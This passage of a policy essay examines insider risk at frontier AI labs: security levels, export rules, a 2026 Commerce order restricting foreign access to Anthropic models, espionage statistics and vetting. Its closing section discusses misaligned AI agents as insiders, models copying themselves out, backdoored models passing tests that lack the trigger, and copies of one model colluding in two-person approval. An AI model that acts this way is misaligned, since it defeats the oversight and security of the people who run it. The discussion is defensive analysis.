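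| Google DeepMind | The EU code, and SL2 for some dangerous models as of 2025 | Google logged file transfers and restricted trade secrets by job, according to prosecutors in the Ding case |

The practices in the last column are real controls, but outsiders can't tell how consistently the companies apply them. In an undated talk called *Security*, a speaker who worked on the SL5 standard guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If the guess was right, most labs were only beginning to build the defenses that RAND thinks are necessary against insiders.

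Nevo doesn't expect competition to fix this. A lab bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and a lab that slows its researchers with security checks may fall behind one that doesn't. Common requirements would reduce that disadvantage among the labs that have to follow them.

### When showing a colleague something is an export

A lab must also follow export law when it decides who may access its technology. The deemed-export rule, which can make a red-teamer's transcript an export, applies equally to source code and chip designs. Whether the lab needs a license depends partly on the foreign person's country. Citizens, permanent residents and protected people such as refugees do not count as foreign persons under this rule. If a Canadian engineer and a Chinese engineer in San Francisco open the same controlled chip design, the company may need a license for the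 Chinese engineer but not for the Canadian.

Chip makers, aerospace companies and universities have worked under the rule for decades. They follow technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, looks for six elements in a plan, according to Just Security: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

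A good plan lets most foreign employees work normally and isolates the few tasks that need a license. Each license application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials review to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until they decide. The exceptions that let many allied nationals work without a license don't cover Chinese nationals.

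For most of AI's recent history, the models themselves were not a large part of this problem. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a January 2025 rule extended controls to model weights, but the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Labs could generally assume that a foreign colleague was allowed to chat with an unreleased model, as long as its answers didn't contain controlled information.

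### The letter of June 12, 2026

That assumption failed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received an order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as a suspension of access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. In legal terms, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

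Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Neither side has publicly accused a foreign employee of anything.

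The government first relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Mayer Brown, the letter didn't mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 but apparently still needed a license for Fable 5, the version with tighter safeguards. On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

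The order's legal basis was open to question. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. BIS had also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it didn't have that power yet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require a review.

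The letter's controls were a poor fit for employees. A foreign engineer at Anthropic lost access under the same wording as an anonymous user in Moscow, even though the engineer already worked inside the company, under its monitoring, and was known to its managers. Speed is valuable in an emergency, and a defender of the letter could say that the government believed a dangerous capability was exposed, used the fastest tool it had, and lifted the controls within three weeks.

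Researchers also had reason to think the letter was more than an accident. According to Just Security, which cites The Information, officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the ban out of an executive order that June.

### Nationality and the record of cases

A ban of that kind would affect many people. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group is much broader than what export law calls foreign persons, because it includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad. Labs don't publish figures for their own staff.

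The strongest statistics in favor of screening by nationality come from Nowrasteh (2021), who opposes broad bans. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Nowrasteh counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, just under 60 percent of them foreign-born. In an average year, about one foreign-born resident in 2.2 million committed such a crime and was identified, compared with one native-born American in 13.1 million. The foreign-born rate was about six times as high.

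Many of these cases have little to do with stealing technology from an employer. Nowrasteh included violations of arms-export law, which made up about two-thirds of the offenses against the government. The list includes 172 people born in Mexico, nearly as many as the 184 born in China, and many of the Mexicans had sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminals. Companies were the victims in only 16.3 percent of cases, or roughly 240 over 30 years.

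The count also depends on who gets caught. In 2018 the Justice Department started its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, and investigators who look harder at one group will find more offenders in it. Nowrasteh suggests that many Chinese spies are experts in their own fields but amateurs at spying, which would make them easier to catch. The list may omit skilled spies of any nationality.

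PERSEREC's file contains only Americans, so it can't supply a better comparison, but it does show how much a citizenship requirement can miss. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and John Walker were all born in the United States, and all three took money from Moscow. Divided loyalties motivated about a third of Herbig's recent spies, but even that share doesn't measure foreign birth, because some of those people were devoted to a cause.

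The wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos is probably the closest historical parallel to an AI lab that depends on immigrants. A rule against foreign-born scientists would have kept out Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, but also Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi, without whom the project would have gone more slowly. It would still have let in Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, Soviet spies born in New York.

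A better argument for nationality rules than the raw rates is that a government can put pressure on its own citizens that it can't easily put on anyone else. It can offer them careers at home, refuse to renew their passports or threaten their parents, and some of this would work on an honest person who had never thought of stealing. Nationality is also quick to check, unlike loyalty, which can't be checked at all. For a handful of jobs with access to the weights of a very dangerous model, a lab might reasonably think any avoidable risk is too much.

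But a lab can usually get the same protection by limiting access. Suppose 1,000 researchers can copy its weights, 700 of them foreign-born. Suppose also that one in 1,000 foreign-born researchers and one in 6,000 American-born researchers steals the weights each year, which matches Nowrasteh's ratio. The lab should expect about 0.75 thefts a year. Removing all 700 foreign-born researchers would reduce this to 0.05. Limiting access to 50 people, chosen without regard to birthplace, would reduce it to about 0.04, and the other 950 could continue the rest of their work.

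A lab can't limit knowledge of its training methods to 50 people as easily as it can limit copies of a file, because the researchers who improve the methods have to understand them. Some screening of the wider research staff may therefore be worthwhile, though its value depends heavily on what the lab screens for.

### Contacts and conduct

The alternative is the contacts review that Just Security recommends. It is based on an arms-export provision under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from controlled technical data, so the decision depends on what people do and whom they deal with.

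The two recent theft cases fit this approach fairly well. Linwei Ding had undisclosed business interests in China. Chenguang Gong was an American citizen, so he would have passed a check for foreign persons. According to prosecutors, he had applied repeatedly to the Chinese government's talent programs over about eight years while working for American technology companies. If a lab had asked both men about outside offers, it would have heard either the truth or a lie it had some chance of discovering.

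Questions about foreign contacts can still single out immigrants, as questions about relatives abroad do. A lab could reduce this unfairness by exempting ordinary family contact and asking everyone about the same few things, such as second jobs, investments, offers from foreign institutions and approaches by strangers. The SL5 draft puts similar duties on SenL-3 staff. Concealment would then be the most useful warning sign, because it is evidence about the individual.

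The main weakness of the method is that a careful spy will conceal things successfully. Google found out about Ding's company only because he spoke at a conference in Beijing. A lab has no good way to search foreign company registers or payments for all its employees.

### Help from the government

The government's offer to help labs with vetting comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the Anthropic letter. It gave the agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, a period that ended in early October.

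The offer is fairly vague. Companies don't have to accept it, and the agencies don't have to provide vetting to those that do. The memorandum doesn't give anyone rights they can enforce in court, so a researcher who loses a job over a mistaken recommendation would need protection from another law. Nevo made a more definite proposal, that the government's cybersecurity and investigation agencies design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. Congress might have to adjust employment law to allow it, and Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

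A Just Security article suggests that government vetting could help foreign researchers keep their jobs, because a lab could point to it if officials questioned their access. Vetting could well help someone who has lived in the country for ten years. But the agencies may know little about a 26-year-old who has just arrived, and an official with no information will be tempted to recommend against access. Vetting also takes time, and if the investigators who handle security clearances did this work too, AI labs would add to an already long queue.

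### Hiring, speed and openness

Most researchers whom American labs turn away will keep doing research. China has programs to recruit them, including some with no earlier ties to the country. According to figures from MacroPolo, a research group that Just Security cites, 38 percent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. If an American lab dismissed its Chinese staff to protect its knowledge, some would take that knowledge to a Chinese competitor, causing the loss the lab was trying to prevent.

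Delay probably costs more than the checks. If a researcher costs a lab $1 million a year and waits three months for access, the lab spends $250,000 during the wait, more than 40 times the price of a Top Secret investigation. Most of that money isn't wasted if the researcher has other work to do. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting, with extra controls to compensate. But if a small team needs one particular person to fix a training run, the delay may cost more than that person's salary.

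Protecting ideas from the most capable states would affect daily life at a lab much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their top two levels to require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers are used to discussing problems with friends at other labs and presenting results at conferences, so some would leave for a university or a less strict employer. Outsiders would also learn less about how the models work, which would make it harder for them to find safety problems the lab has missed.

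The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and estimates of their benefits varied just as widely. Supporters can reply that openness has risks too, because a method shared at a conference reaches every government at once. A sensible compromise may be to impose the strictest rules only on the custodians of the model weights, since it is easier to ask a few dozen well-paid people to accept those rules, knowing what they involve, than to ask a thousand.

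### AI agents as engineers

AI already writes most of the code at leading labs, and AI agents are taking over other engineering tasks. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, and the draft lets models run experiments outside the enclaves.

AI agents could make access much easier to limit, because an engineer who asks an agent to restart a training run and gets back a short report doesn't need to log in to the machine that holds the weights. A lab might then cut the number of people with access to the low tens, as some of RAND's experts wanted, without slowing down. It could also afford to vet those people properly. At the government's price, Top Secret investigations of 30 people would cost less than $180,000.

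But each remaining engineer would matter more. If ten engineers each direct 100 agents, one malicious engineer controls a tenth of the lab's engineering work. Review also becomes harder. If the agents together propose 1,000 changes a day, each engineer has to check 100, which leaves under five minutes per change in an eight-hour day. A harmful change that a colleague might once have noticed could easily get through.

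The agents themselves may also be a threat. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a model whose goals differ from its developers' intentions can pose the same kind of risk inside a government agency as a human employee, and that existing insider programs have not adapted. The European Commission's code already treats models as possible insiders. Companies that sign it agree to run models in isolated environments so that the models can't copy themselves out. The SL5 draft acknowledges the danger but leaves measures specific to it for a later version.

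Some personnel controls work better on AI agents than on people. A company can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy. It can give the agent access to only the files a task requires and withdraw that access when the task ends. Vetting is less dependable. The equivalent of a background check is a test before deployment, and a model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

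Two-person control needs the most rethinking. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so if someone has planted a backdoor in one, the other has it too and may approve the harmful act. A different company's model would be a better check, though it may have learned from some of the same poisoned web pages. For copying weights or changing safeguards, at least one of the two approvals should come from a person who understands the request.

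Although an AI agent has no citizenship, nationality rules still apply to the researcher who directs it. If a foreign researcher asks an agent to summarize a controlled file, the lab may have made an export even if no person opened the file. An agent should therefore never have wider access than the person it works for. The lab also needs to record who gave each instruction, because an engineer could hide a theft by having an agent carry it out.
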